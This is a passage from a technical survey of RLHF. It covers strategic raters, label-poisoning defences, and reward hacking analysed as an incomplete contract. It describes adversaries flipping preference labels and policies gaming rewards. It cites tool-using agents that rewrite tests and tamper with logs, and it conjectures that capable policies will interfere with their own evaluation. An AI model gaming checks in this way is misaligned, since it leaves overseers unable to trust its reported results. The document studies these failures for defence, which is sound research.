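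The damage can be much larger. Suppose four raters each give accuracy a weight of 1, and a fifth cares only about a second feature. Response A has almost one unit of accuracy. Response B has 0.01 units of the second feature, and slightly more of a third feature, which nobody values, than A has of accuracy. If the fifth rater claims a weight of 4 on the third feature, B narrowly wins, and the raters' true total payoff falls from about 4 to 0.01. The lie works because one rater can claim a preference as strong as those of the other four combined. A tighter cap on the weights would stop it, but would also prevent honest raters from reporting unusually strong preferences.

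Developers who pool all comparisons without tracking who made them face a related problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recounts a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that a reward model trained on such a pool implicitly uses the Borda count. Under this voting rule, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. If three raters rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C, then A wins by 8 points to 7. The two raters who prefer B can make it win by ranking A last, which cuts A's score to 6.

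### Why a strategyproof method must sometimes do badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method of combining reports from $k$ raters has a worst-case welfare ratio of at most $1/k$. With 100 raters, this means that for some sets of preferences the method achieves no more than about 1% of the best possible welfare, and collecting more comparisons does not help.

The proof treats training as an election. Suppose a prompt has several possible responses, each with its own feature, so that a rater can value each one separately. Every rater gives their favourite response a value of 1, their second choice a value just below 1, and the others values close to zero. Any training method then acts as a voting rule that selects a response from the raters' rankings. If raters can never gain by lying to the training method, they can never gain by lying to the voting rule either.

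The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that any strategyproof voting rule that can elect at least three different candidates must have a dictator, a voter whose favourite always wins. Suppose the dictator's favourite response is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The rule picks the dictator's favourite, for a total payoff of about 1, although the dictator's second choice would have given almost $k$. A rule can avoid having a dictator by always choosing between the same two responses. But then all the raters may agree that two other responses are the best, and get payoffs close to zero from the available ones.

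Language models choose responses at random, so the proof also has to cover lotteries. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a later theorem by Gibbard and treat a randomised strategyproof method as a mixture of dictators and rules restricted to two responses. In their example, each rater has a different favourite, but all raters have the same second choice. A dictator never picks the shared second choice, so the total payoff again stays near 1 when almost $k$ was possible. This step has a gap because Gibbard's theorem also permits a rule that picks a random rater and tosses a coin between that rater's top two responses. Such a rule would select the shared response half the time. But it does badly when the shared response is every rater's close third choice, so a repaired proof may well give much the same limit.

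The theorem assumes that raters can have any preferences. A developer can avoid its conclusion by assuming more about the preferences or the available policies, by tolerating small gains from lying, or by using payments.

### The pessimistic median

The median of the five raters' weights is −0.1. It stays there if the last rater reports 1, or even a million, instead of 0.2. That rater could move the median only by reporting a weight below −0.1, which would push it further from what they want. The three raters who want an informal policy already have one, so nobody can gain by lying.

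The median protects less against a rater who wants to cause trouble. A saboteur whose preference is −0.1 might report 1, which would raise the median to 0.1 and make the policy formal. A strategic rater with the same preference would never do this.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to many features and noisy comparisons. Their algorithm, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs* (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

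1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, from that rater's own $n$ comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights the rater reported.
3. Take one point from each rater's region and compute the median of each feature's weight. Doing this for every combination of points gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its payoff under the least favourable median in that set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

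The guarantee requires what the paper calls a hyperrectangle assumption, which is that the average feature values policies can reach form a box. The developer can then raise or lower any feature without affecting the others. The best policy therefore depends only on the sign of each median, and each feature becomes a separate vote like the one on formality.

Real responses often involve trade-offs, and raters can then manipulate the median. Suppose a policy must give either short answers or detailed ones, and three raters value these at (0.6, 0.5), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.1). The medians are 0.4 for short and 0.5 for detailed, so the policy gives detailed answers. The first rater prefers short ones. If this rater reports a value of 0 for detailed answers, their median falls to 0.1 and the policy switches to short answers. The first rater gains 0.1, but the total value to all three raters falls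 by 0.2.

Even with the box, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. A rater whose true weight on a feature is slightly positive may, by bad luck, make choices that suggest a negative one. Exaggerating protects against this. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the most that rater $i$ can gain by lying is

$$C\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\kappa_i$ is smaller when the rater's comparisons cover more of what any policy might do. The welfare shortfall is at most

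$$C\sqrt{\frac{d \log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The same bound holds if raters exaggerate to protect themselves, since they have no reason to reverse the sign of a preference.

These bounds require a lot of data. With 100 raters, 10 features and 1,000 comparisons per rater, and ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage terms, the possible gain from lying is about 0.1, but the shortfall bound is 0.3 + 10, which is useless if payoffs are around 1. Reducing the second term to 0.3 would take a million comparisons per rater, about 19 years of work at 1,000 a week. The true shortfall may be far smaller than the bound, but Kleine Buening and colleagues ran no experiments that would show this.

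The first term may not shrink as raters join, although it is supposed to. It shrinks when the median of their weights approaches the mean, which happens if preferences are spread symmetrically around the mean, but not in general. If 60% of raters have a weight of −0.1 and 40% have a weight of 1, the median stays at −0.1 and the mean at 0.34 no matter how many raters the developer hires.

### Voting on each choice

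The median settles each feature separately. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, instead settle each choice the deployed model will face. They treat deployment as a long list of decisions between two responses, and a rater's payoff as the sum over these decisions. For each decision, the method uses only which response a rater prefers, not how strongly, so raters cannot exaggerate the strength of their preferences. An extra vote for a response can never make it less likely, so an honest vote is best for each decision and therefore best overall. This result does not require the box assumption.

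One such rule picks a random rater for each decision and does what that rater wants. A single model can produce the same results on average. For example, if three of five raters prefer informal answers, the model gives informal answers 60% of the time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof, meaning no rater gains by misreporting, if the training and deployment questions match and each rater always clicks on the response they prefer. If raters' choices are instead noisy, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, a rater can gain by exaggerating their preferences, which makes their clicks more consistent. There is no optimal amount of exaggeration, because multiplying one's true weights by a larger number always helps a little more.

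The analysis assumes that the model gives each response a probability equal to its share of the raters' votes. In the best-response formula, this happens when $\beta = 1$ and the reference model assigns equal probability to the two responses. Developers often use a smaller $\beta$, which raises the probability of the majority's choice above its vote share, so the result doesn't directly apply in those cases.

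The random-rater rule ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can therefore achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare, for example when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They then fitted weights to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the last from 2,387 people. On these datasets, the rule lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare. For the chatbot responses, though, it left some people worse off than a model that chose at random would have. Ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare also did this.

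### Charging raters for their influence

Economists have another way to make honesty pay, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment. Each participant pays for the loss that their report causes to the others. Let $W_{-i}(\pi)$ be the total payoff that everyone except $i$ reports for policy $\pi$, including any penalty for leaving the reference model. If the developer chooses $\hat\pi$, participant $i$ pays

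$$p_i = \max_{\pi} W_{-i}(\pi) - W_{-i}(\hat\pi).$$

The participant is left with $v_i(\hat\pi) + W_{-i}(\hat\pi)$, minus a term they can't affect, where $v_i$ is their true payoff. The developer maximises this same sum when $i$ is honest, so $i$ can't do better by misreporting.

In the formality example, the last rater's lie makes the policy formal. This lowers the others' total payoff from 0.5 to −0.5, so the liar owes 1. The rater gains only 0.4 from the lie and so ends up worse off. When everyone reports honestly, no rater changes the outcome at the others' expense, so nobody pays.

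Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study misreporting by groups that share one fine-tuned model, such as the departments of a company. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying. For example, a group whose scores are all positive but not all equal can always gain by understating the score of its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report. VCG-style payments make honesty the best strategy, or approximately the best if the reports contain errors. In experiments with real language models, the researchers also found that groups could gain by lying.

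In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) have each rater divide 100% among the possible answers to show how much they like each one. The rater's payoff depends on how close the combined distribution is to their own, minus a charge, which the researchers design so that honest reporting gives the best payoff. This method captures strength of preference directly, but it demands more from raters than choosing between two responses. It also assumes that raters care about the combined distribution itself, when they may care about what the policy does.

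Sun and colleagues' payments suit departments, which expect to pay for a custom model, better than hired raters, who expect to be paid. A company could deduct the charge from raters' wages, but it would have to express political or moral preferences in dollars, and richer raters could afford more influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose median rule needs no payments, say that financial incentives are often impractical in real applications. Cai and Li note that most incentive schemes assume raters are contracted professionals, which leaves out the ordinary chatbot users who also supply comparisons.

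VCG payments are also vulnerable to collusion. Suppose both raters who want a formal policy report a weight of 1. The total becomes 1.4 and would stay positive if either rater dropped out. Neither report changes the outcome alone, so both raters pay nothing. The policy becomes formal, whereas the median would have stayed at −0.1.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reward accurate raters with more influence. Raters give feedback over many rounds, and the system combines it in a weighted average. The system adjusts the weights as it tries to identify the most accurate rater, so a rater who lies now risks losing influence later. This method requires no payments, but raters must stay for many rounds. It also assumes that accuracy has a clear meaning, as it does for factual questions. On questions of taste, the system may mistake an honest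 minority for inaccurate raters and reduce their weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues also object that raters in this model try to influence the estimated reward rather than the final policy.

### Limiting the damage from false labels

An adversary may not respond to incentives at all. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who inspects the whole dataset and then alters up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons by reversing the preference, changing the responses' features, or both.

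Their defence looks for comparisons that don't fit with the rest. Ordinary training chooses the weights that best explain all $N$ comparisons. *Trimmed* training also chooses which ones to leave out:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \max_{S:\,|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N}\; \sum_{i \in S} \log P_\theta(o_i \mid x_i),$$

where $o_i$ is the recorded preference in comparison $x_i$. The algorithm fits the weights, drops the share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons that the fit explains worst, fits again, and repeats until the improvement is negligible. If the attacker may also have altered features, the algorithm filters out suspicious ones beforehand. In the harder cases, where the data cover the possible responses less well, it keeps a whole set of plausible rewards and chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable one.

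The political example from earlier shows what trimming does. In 100 comparisons of the neutral and left-leaning answers, honest raters prefer the neutral one 73 times. An attacker reverses some of those 73 labels, and the developer trims as many labels as the attacker may have changed. The learned gap is the neutral answer's score minus the left-leaning one's, and the best-response formula with $\beta = 1$ gives the policy's share of neutral answers.

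| Labels | Gap without trimming | Neutral share | Gap with trimming | Neutral share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reversed, 10 trimmed | 0.53 | 16% | 0.85 | 21% |
| 25 reversed, 25 trimmed | −0.08 | 9% | −0.82 | 5% |
| None reversed, 10 trimmed | 0.99 | 23% | 1.46 | 32% |

With 10 false labels, trimming undoes most of the damage. With 25, the false labels help form a majority, so trimming throws out honest labels and makes the result worse.

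Mandal and colleagues prove three bounds on how far the final policy falls short of the best one. If the comparisons cover every feature well, the shortfall is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$. Under weaker coverage assumptions, it grows like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. If 1% of the data is false ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), these terms are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by factors that grow with the number of features. More data doesn't remove this part of the error. They tested the method only in preliminary simulations of a large grid world and leave language models to future work.

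Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every comparison but give each one a correction $\delta_i$, which can explain away a surprising label at a price $\lambda$. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[-\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i}) + \delta_i\big) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|\Big].$$

In ordinary training, the gradient of a label's loss with respect to the gap between the two scores has a magnitude equal to the probability that the reward model gives to the opposite choice, so it is close to 1 for a very surprising label. The correction caps this magnitude at $\lambda$. Most corrections should be zero, so the few large ones also help identify labels worth checking.

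Bukharin and colleagues prove that this method eventually learns the true reward if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset, for example from 100 among 10,000 labels to 1,000 among a million. The guarantee doesn't apply if a constant 1% of labels are false, though Mandal and colleagues' bounds cover that case. Bukharin and colleagues tested their method on language models and robot control, and it made the learned reward more robust to several kinds of altered labels with almost no extra computation.

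Newer work changes what the attacker can see or what the developer trains. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the attacker sees labels arrive one at a time and can reverse up to $C$ of them. The learner gets only one label for each attempt at a task, so it can't use repeated labels to average out false ones. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the fixed-share model to several agents that act together, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies label-flip attacks on DPO.

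Trimming requires a value for $\varepsilon$, and the learner in the one-at-a-time model needs an upper limit on $C$. A developer who guesses too low leaves false labels in, and one who guesses too high throws out honest ones. These methods also work poorly against the strategic rater who clicks on formal answers 73% of the time instead of 55%, because each of those clicks looks like an ordinary label rather than an outlier. If every rater exaggerates, there is also no honest majority to compare them with.

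### What each defence costs when everyone is honest

A developer usually doesn't know whether anyone is lying, so it matters how a defence affects honest feedback. When raters report honestly, VCG payments lead to the same policy as adding up the raters' payoffs. The drawbacks are the payments themselves and the trouble of collecting them.

Using the median instead of the mean can change the policy, though it doesn't in the formality example, where both are negative. If three raters have a weight of −0.1 and two have a weight of 1, the median makes the policy informal and the average payoff is −0.34, whereas a formal policy would give 0.34. The algorithm also uses data inefficiently because it estimates each rater's weights separately. If all the raters want the same thing, a developer could pool their comparisons and get an error of order $\sqrt{d/(kn)}$. Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound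 for that case is of order $k\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 1,000 times larger with 100 raters.

Picking a random rater for each decision lowers the average payoff whenever raters disagree. In the formality example, the policy would be informal 60% of the time and its average payoff would be 0.012, a fifth of what a consistently informal policy gives.

Trimming distorts honest feedback in the other direction. The last row of the table has no false labels, but the algorithm still drops 10 votes for the left-leaning answer because it fits those votes worst. The learned gap grows from 0.99 to 1.46, as if the raters agreed more than they do. Bukharin and colleagues' correction has almost the same effect at $\lambda = 0.5$, widening the gap to 1.48. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this distortion but gives less protection. Both methods reduce the influence of honest raters with a minority view, whose labels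 look much like an attacker's.

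## What follows from treating the reward as a contract with the model?

Careful, honest raters give a developer better measurements, but the developer still has to turn them into a reward that gets the policy to behave well. The developer is now the principal, the policy is the agent, and the reward is the contract between them.

### Gaps in the contract

A homeowner's contract with a builder usually covers the price, the materials and the completion date. It probably doesn't require the builder to keep dust out of the bedroom. Economists call a contract *incomplete* when it leaves out things the parties care about, because nobody thought of them or nobody could prove a breach. Such contracts work fairly well between people because law and custom supply many of the missing terms and most builders know them.

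Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this idea to AI in 2019. As Wang and colleagues describe their argument, the reward model is an incomplete contract, and reward hacking happens in its gaps. No court or custom fills in what a reward omits, so anything omitted has no weight. One remedy would be an AI that fills the gaps as a decent builder does. A language model may already be able to do some of this because its training text includes a great deal about what people expect of each other, but training against a reward can make it less likely to do so.

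The comparison with pay is limited because an employer has to pay a promised bonus, whereas a developer can give a response any reward at no cost. The usual objective also counts only the average reward, so the policy needs no compensation for risk, unlike the raters who faced uncertain bonuses.

### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how to pay an agent who has several tasks when the principal can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but miss qualities such as curiosity and creative thinking. Critics said that teachers would neglect whatever the tests missed, and that a fixed salary would be better.

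Suppose the teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills and $t_2$ into everything else, at a personal cost $C(t_1,t_2)$. Pay rises with the test scores at a rate $\alpha$. Teachers like some of their work, so they do some of the second task for nothing, up to the point where a little more of it would start to be a burden. If $t_1$ goes up by one unit, the teacher gets back to that point by changing $t_2$ by $-C_{12}/C_{22}$, where the subscripts denote second derivatives of the cost. Write $B_1$ and $B_2$ for what one more unit of each task is worth to the school. If the test is accurate, the best rate of pay is

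$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

which is the value of the extra test preparation minus the value of what it displaces. A noisy test and a risk-averse teacher lower the rate further.

If an hour of either task is worth $10 to the school, and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of other teaching, the school should pay $5 per measured hour of basic skills. If it displaces a full hour, the best rate is zero, and the critics are right about the fixed salary. If an hour on basic skills instead makes the teacher willing to do an extra half-hour of other teaching, the rate should be $15.

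Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best whenever the unmeasured task is essential and competes one-for-one with the measured task, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. They think this helps explain why incentive pay is rarer than simpler theories predict. Fast-food franchisees, who benefit from their restaurants' long-term value, kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants, whose care for that value is hard to measure, typically got no performance pay.

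For a language model, the closest equivalent to a fixed wage is a weak reward or a large KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to how the reference model behaved without a reward. The multitask model suggests that this can be the right choice for a quality like politeness if candour also matters and the reward model can't detect it.

### An index of distortion

Wang and Huang adapt the multitask model to AI. They start from axioms that they think no alignment researcher would deny:

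1. The quality of an output has several dimensions.
2. The evaluation captures fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The policy responds to the evaluation.
4. The policy's resources, such as computation, are finite.

A fifth axiom concerns tools and comes up below. There are $N$ qualities, and the developer gives quality $i$ a weight $w_i$. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort among them, and each quality improves with its own effort, with diminishing returns. The evaluation covers only the first $K$ qualities and gives them reward weights $r_i$. The policy behaves as if its own weights were

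$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{for a measured quality,}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{for an unmeasured one.}\end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the policy follows the evaluation instead of the developer's real aims. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing the policy's behaviour with and without evaluation. Their *distortion index*, $D_i = \tilde w_i / w_i$, is always lowest for the unmeasured qualities, where it equals $1-\lambda$.

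Suppose a developer weights accuracy and tact at 1 each, each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it, and total effort is 1. Only accuracy is measured, with a reward weight of 1, and $\lambda = 0.5$. The effective weights are then 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for tact. The policy divides its effort so that slightly more on either quality would raise its weighted total by the same amount. With square roots, this makes effort proportional to the square of the weight, so accuracy gets 0.8 and tact gets 0.2, while the developer would have wanted 0.5 each. The total value to the developer falls from 1.414 to 1.342, about 5%.

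The index correctly ranks accuracy above tact. But the example contradicts Wang and Huang's claim that a measured quality gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1. The index for accuracy is 1, yet its effort rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the reward weight were 0.5, the index would be 0.75 and effort would still rise to 0.69. Whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities, so a developer who checked only for values above 1 would miss some of the distortion.

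### How much of the result is assumed

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium that no alignment method can remove. The proof follows directly from the formula for the effective weights. The formula cuts an unmeasured quality's weight by a fraction $\lambda$ and adds nothing back, so the model must shift effort from that quality to the measured ones. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the formula describes real training.

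The second axiom does not imply the formula. The developer's own objective, the weighted sum of all the qualities, is a single number, so a reward equal to it would have one dimension and cause no distortion. This undercuts Wang and Huang's argument that a single overall score is the worst kind of evaluation because it compresses every quality into one dimension. The harm comes from qualities that have the wrong weight in the reward, and Wang and Huang assume from the start that some have no weight at all. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger more precisely, without any economics. An evaluator can give the same score to responses that people would value very differently, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. Reward models surely do this, given how often they mispredict raters' choices. How badly they do it depends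 on the reward model and can't be derived from the number of dimensions.

The condition that $\lambda$ is above zero is a mild one, since training would be pointless if the policy ignored the evaluation. The stronger assumption is in the other term, $(1-\lambda)w_i$, which gives the policy the developer's true priorities without any reward. If the developer in the example sets the reward weight to 0, the two effective weights become equal and the policy splits its effort perfectly. So in this formal model, a reward that covers only some of the qualities can only make the outcome worse, and the developer does best with no evaluation. Developers use rewards because the reference model doesn't yet do what they want, but the formal model leaves out that benefit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model includes it, because pay can raise the agent's total effort as well as redirect it.

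Each quality also depends only on the effort put into it. In practice, looking up a source may make an answer both more accurate and better argued, so rewarding accuracy improves the argument too. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion, but say some remains unless the measured qualities track the unmeasured ones perfectly.

Even where the formula holds, the loss may be tiny. In the example, the value falls by 0.14% when $\lambda = 0.1$ and by 23% when $\lambda = 0.9$. A developer therefore needs an estimate of $\lambda$ to judge how much the unavoidable distortion matters.

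Wang and Huang have not tested the index on a real model and list such tests as future work. They say a developer can compute it before deployment, because a reward model is differentiable and its gradient shows what it responds to. But the gradient shows how the score changes with the numbers that represent the text. Turning that into a weight on tact requires measuring tact first, which was the original problem. The theory fits flattery and needless length, but researchers had documented both long before, so they don't show that the index can predict a new failure. A better test would be to compute the index for a new reward model, record the predicted ranking, train a policy and see which qualities get worse.

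### When reweighting cannot help

In the cases so far, the developer's weights were wrong but could in principle be corrected. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the reward depends on coarse features and no choice of weights produces the desired output. In this setup, the principal can choose any reward that rises with the features, and the model divides a limited budget among different aspects of its output.

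Suppose the reward depends only on two features, how expert and how readable an answer seems. A hundred words of careful explanation add 1 point to each. A hundred words of confident assertion add 3 points to apparent expertise, and a hundred words of tidy formatting add 3 to readability. The model can replace the explanation with fifty words of assertion and fifty of formatting, which add 1.5 points to each feature instead of 1. This earns more under every reward that rises with the two features, so no such reward can make the model explain anything. The developer needs a new feature, such as a check on whether the explanation is correct.

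Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan show that a developer can sometimes get around this limit by giving several copies of a model different rewards and combining their outputs. They illustrate this with three OpenAI models and a toy task, in which the designer wanted a list of papers with a particular balance of topics but could ask only for broader topics. The "rewards" were instructions in the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about training.

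### Agents with many tools

A model that can search, run code and send email has more ways to do badly than one that only writes. Wang and Huang's fifth axiom says that every tool adds at least one quality to get right, and that some fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs of tools each add another, such as whether the model passes the search results to the code correctly. With $T$ tools, the number of qualities is at least

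$$N(T) \geq T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

The number of pairs grows with the square of $T$. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities that get measured tends to zero. This seems right, though real tasks use only some of the possible pairs.

Wang and Huang then infer that hacking gets worse without bound, which doesn't follow from their model. The table below extends the earlier example, with equally valued qualities, $\lambda = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and one measured quality per tool. The loss is the share of the best possible value that the developer misses.

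| Tools | Qualities | Share measured | Loss, reward weight always 1 | Loss, reward weight $N/K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 53% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 3.3% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

In the fourth column, the loss shrinks as coverage falls. Almost every quality is then unmeasured and has the same reduced weight, so the policy divides its effort among these qualities nearly as the developer would, and the few measured ones can't take much effort away. The loss grows only if the reward puts more weight on each measured quality as coverage falls. In the last column, the reward weights always add up to $N$, so with 1,000 tools each measured quality has a reward weight of about 101. Something like this could happen if developers train a tool-using agent intensively on one final test of success. Wang and Huang suggest giving one base model tool sets of different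 sizes and seeing how it does on qualities the evaluation leaves out, which could help settle the question.

They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable policy will spend some effort making its work harder to evaluate. While the policy is weak, it gains more from doing the work. As the returns to further work diminish, interfering with the evaluation becomes worthwhile, and beyond that point a more capable policy could leave the developer worse off. They have only a partial argument for this, but interference already happens. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists rewritten tests and tampered logs among the exploits of agents with tools. Other researchers try to detect such exploits with adversarially trained models, or change the reward during training.

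### Choosing a reward with the response in mind

Even if the developer has a good estimate of what the user wants, using that estimate as the reward may be a mistake. In the political example, exaggerated rewards of 0 and 3 served the user better than the true values of 1 and 2. Wang and colleagues ask how far and in what pattern the developer should exaggerate. In their Stackelberg game, the supplier of the reward moves first and can choose any reward between 0 and a cap $B$.

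An earlier method with the same order of moves, by Chakraborty and colleagues, required second derivatives of the policy, which are impractical to compute for a large language model. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the exact formula for the best response. Write $a(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$ for the boost that the formula gives to the reference probability of response $y$. The cap keeps this boost between 1 and $M = e^{B/\beta}$. If $u(y)$ is the response's value to the user, the leader wants to maximise

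$$U(a) = \frac{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,a(y)\,u(y)}{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,a(y)}.$$

Take some target $v$ and consider whether the leader can reach it. Multiplying out the fraction shows that $U(a) \geq v$ exactly when

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,a(y)\,\big(u(y) - v\big) \geq 0.$$

Each response now contributes to the sum separately, so the leader maximizes the sum by giving the full boost $M$ to every response worth more than $v$ and no boost to any response worth less. This maximum falls steadily as $v$ rises, so it reaches zero at exactly one value of $v$, which is the best average utility the leader can achieve. The best reward therefore has a threshold at the average utility the resulting policy delivers, with $B$ for responses above it and 0 for those below.

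For example, suppose the reference model gives three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 to the user. The largest allowed boost is 4.

| Reward | Boosts | Response probabilities | Average utility | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.350 | 0 |
| Proportional to utility | 1, 2, 4 | 0.26, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.579 | 0.16 |
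| Best two responses | 1, 4, 4 | 0.20, 0.48, 0.32 | 0.560 | 0.19 |
| Best response only | 1, 1, 4 | 0.31, 0.19, 0.50 | 0.594 | 0.22 |
| Proportional, larger cap | 1, 2.3, 5.2 | 0.23, 0.31, 0.47 | 0.620 | 0.22 |

With a cap of 4, the leader should reward only the best response. The middle response is worth 0.5, below the resulting average of 0.594, so boosting it would lower the average. If the cap were 2, the achievable average would be below 0.5, and the leader should reward the middle response as well. The number of responses the leader should reward therefore depends on the cap.

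The last row uses a reward proportional to utility and raises the largest boost to 5.2, so that the policy drifts exactly as far from the reference model as it does under the threshold reward. The user then gets 0.620, more than under the threshold reward. This holds in general, because a policy trained on the true utility maximises average utility minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so no other policy with the same divergence can have a higher average. The threshold reward is best when the reward is capped, but a reward proportional to utility, with a smaller $\beta$, is best when drift is limited. Wang and colleagues justify the cap mainly as a way to limit drift, and by that standard the threshold reward has no advantage.

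A cap can also limit the harm from errors in the reward model. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses are worthless, but the reward model scores them at 3. With an uncapped reward proportional to the score, these responses would get a boost of 64 and make up about a quarter of the policy's output. Under the threshold reward, their boost would be 4 and their share about 2.5%. But clipping the plain reward at 1 would protect the user about as well, so the threshold adds little protection beyond what the cap provides.

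### Tests on real models

Wang and colleagues tried the idea on *inference-time alignment*, which leaves the model's weights alone and steers it while it writes. They used two existing methods. ARGS scores each candidate for the next token with the reward model. Controlled Decoding trains a separate predictor of the reward that the finished response will earn. For both, the researchers replaced the plain reward with a smoothed threshold,

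$$r(x,y) = B\,\sigma\big(\alpha\,(u(x,y) - m(x))\big),$$

where $m(x)$ is the estimated threshold for prompt $x$ and $\alpha$ here sets how sharp the step is. A hard step turned out to be too sensitive in practice when the cap was large. They estimated the threshold from ten candidates at a time. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, and from SHP, which is based on Reddit posts.

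The table gives the average score from the reward model. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged the shaped version at least as good as the plain one.

| Model and prompts | Method | No steering | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Win or tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | Controlled Decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
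| Qwen3-8B, SHP | ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | Controlled Decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 | 64.0% |
| Llama3-8B, HH-RLHF | ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

The shaped reward scored higher in every comparison, and also on a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, where it raised the average from −6.80 to −6.31. Most of the gains are smaller than the gain from steering itself. Controlled Decoding is missing for Llama because it failed to improve that model even with the plain reward. The GPT-4 figures look stronger than they are because ties count as successes. Two equally good systems would score above 50%, so a result of 59.3% may reflect very little improvement.

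In this table, the same reward model guided the writing and graded it, so reward hacking is hard to rule out. Wang and colleagues checked for this by grading some responses with a different reward model, and the shaped reward still did best. It raised the score from 3.20 to 3.40 when one Skywork model guided the writing and another graded it, but only from −4.58 to −4.52 when a Skywork model guided the writing and UltraRM graded it. UltraRM and that Skywork model disagreed on 40% of the pairs they ranked, so what the experiments call the user's utility depends a good deal on which reward model supplies it.

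Another experiment supports the cap more directly. With no cap, stronger steering led to reward hacking by ARGS on HH-RLHF. Its score kept rising, while the share of responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered model's fell below 40%. When the researchers capped the reward for each token at 2, the scores were lower but GPT-4's ratings held up. To separate the effect of the threshold from that of the cap, they also tested a reward that was only clipped, using Qwen on the SHP prompts. It scored 3.29 with ARGS and 2.96 with Controlled Decoding, compared with 3.40 and 3.37 for the shaped reward.

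These comparisons bear on the objection about drift because the researchers first found the strength at which the plain reward worked best before hacking or incoherence set in, then used that strength for every method. A stronger plain reward would presumably not have closed the gap. But the researchers also tuned the cap and sharpness of the shaped reward, which gave it more chances to do well. The theory also doesn't fully describe the experiments, since it assumes a policy that samples whole responses from the best-response distribution, whereas the tested systems pick the highest-scoring token at each step. Nobody has yet reported whether the shaping helps when the reward trains the model's weights, and Wang and colleagues leave that question to future work.

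### When the language model leads

STA-RLHF, a method that Makar-Limanov and colleagues proposed in 2024, reverses the order of moves by making the language model the leader and the reward model the follower. This order fits repeated training, in which each new reward model learns from comparisons of the current policy's responses.

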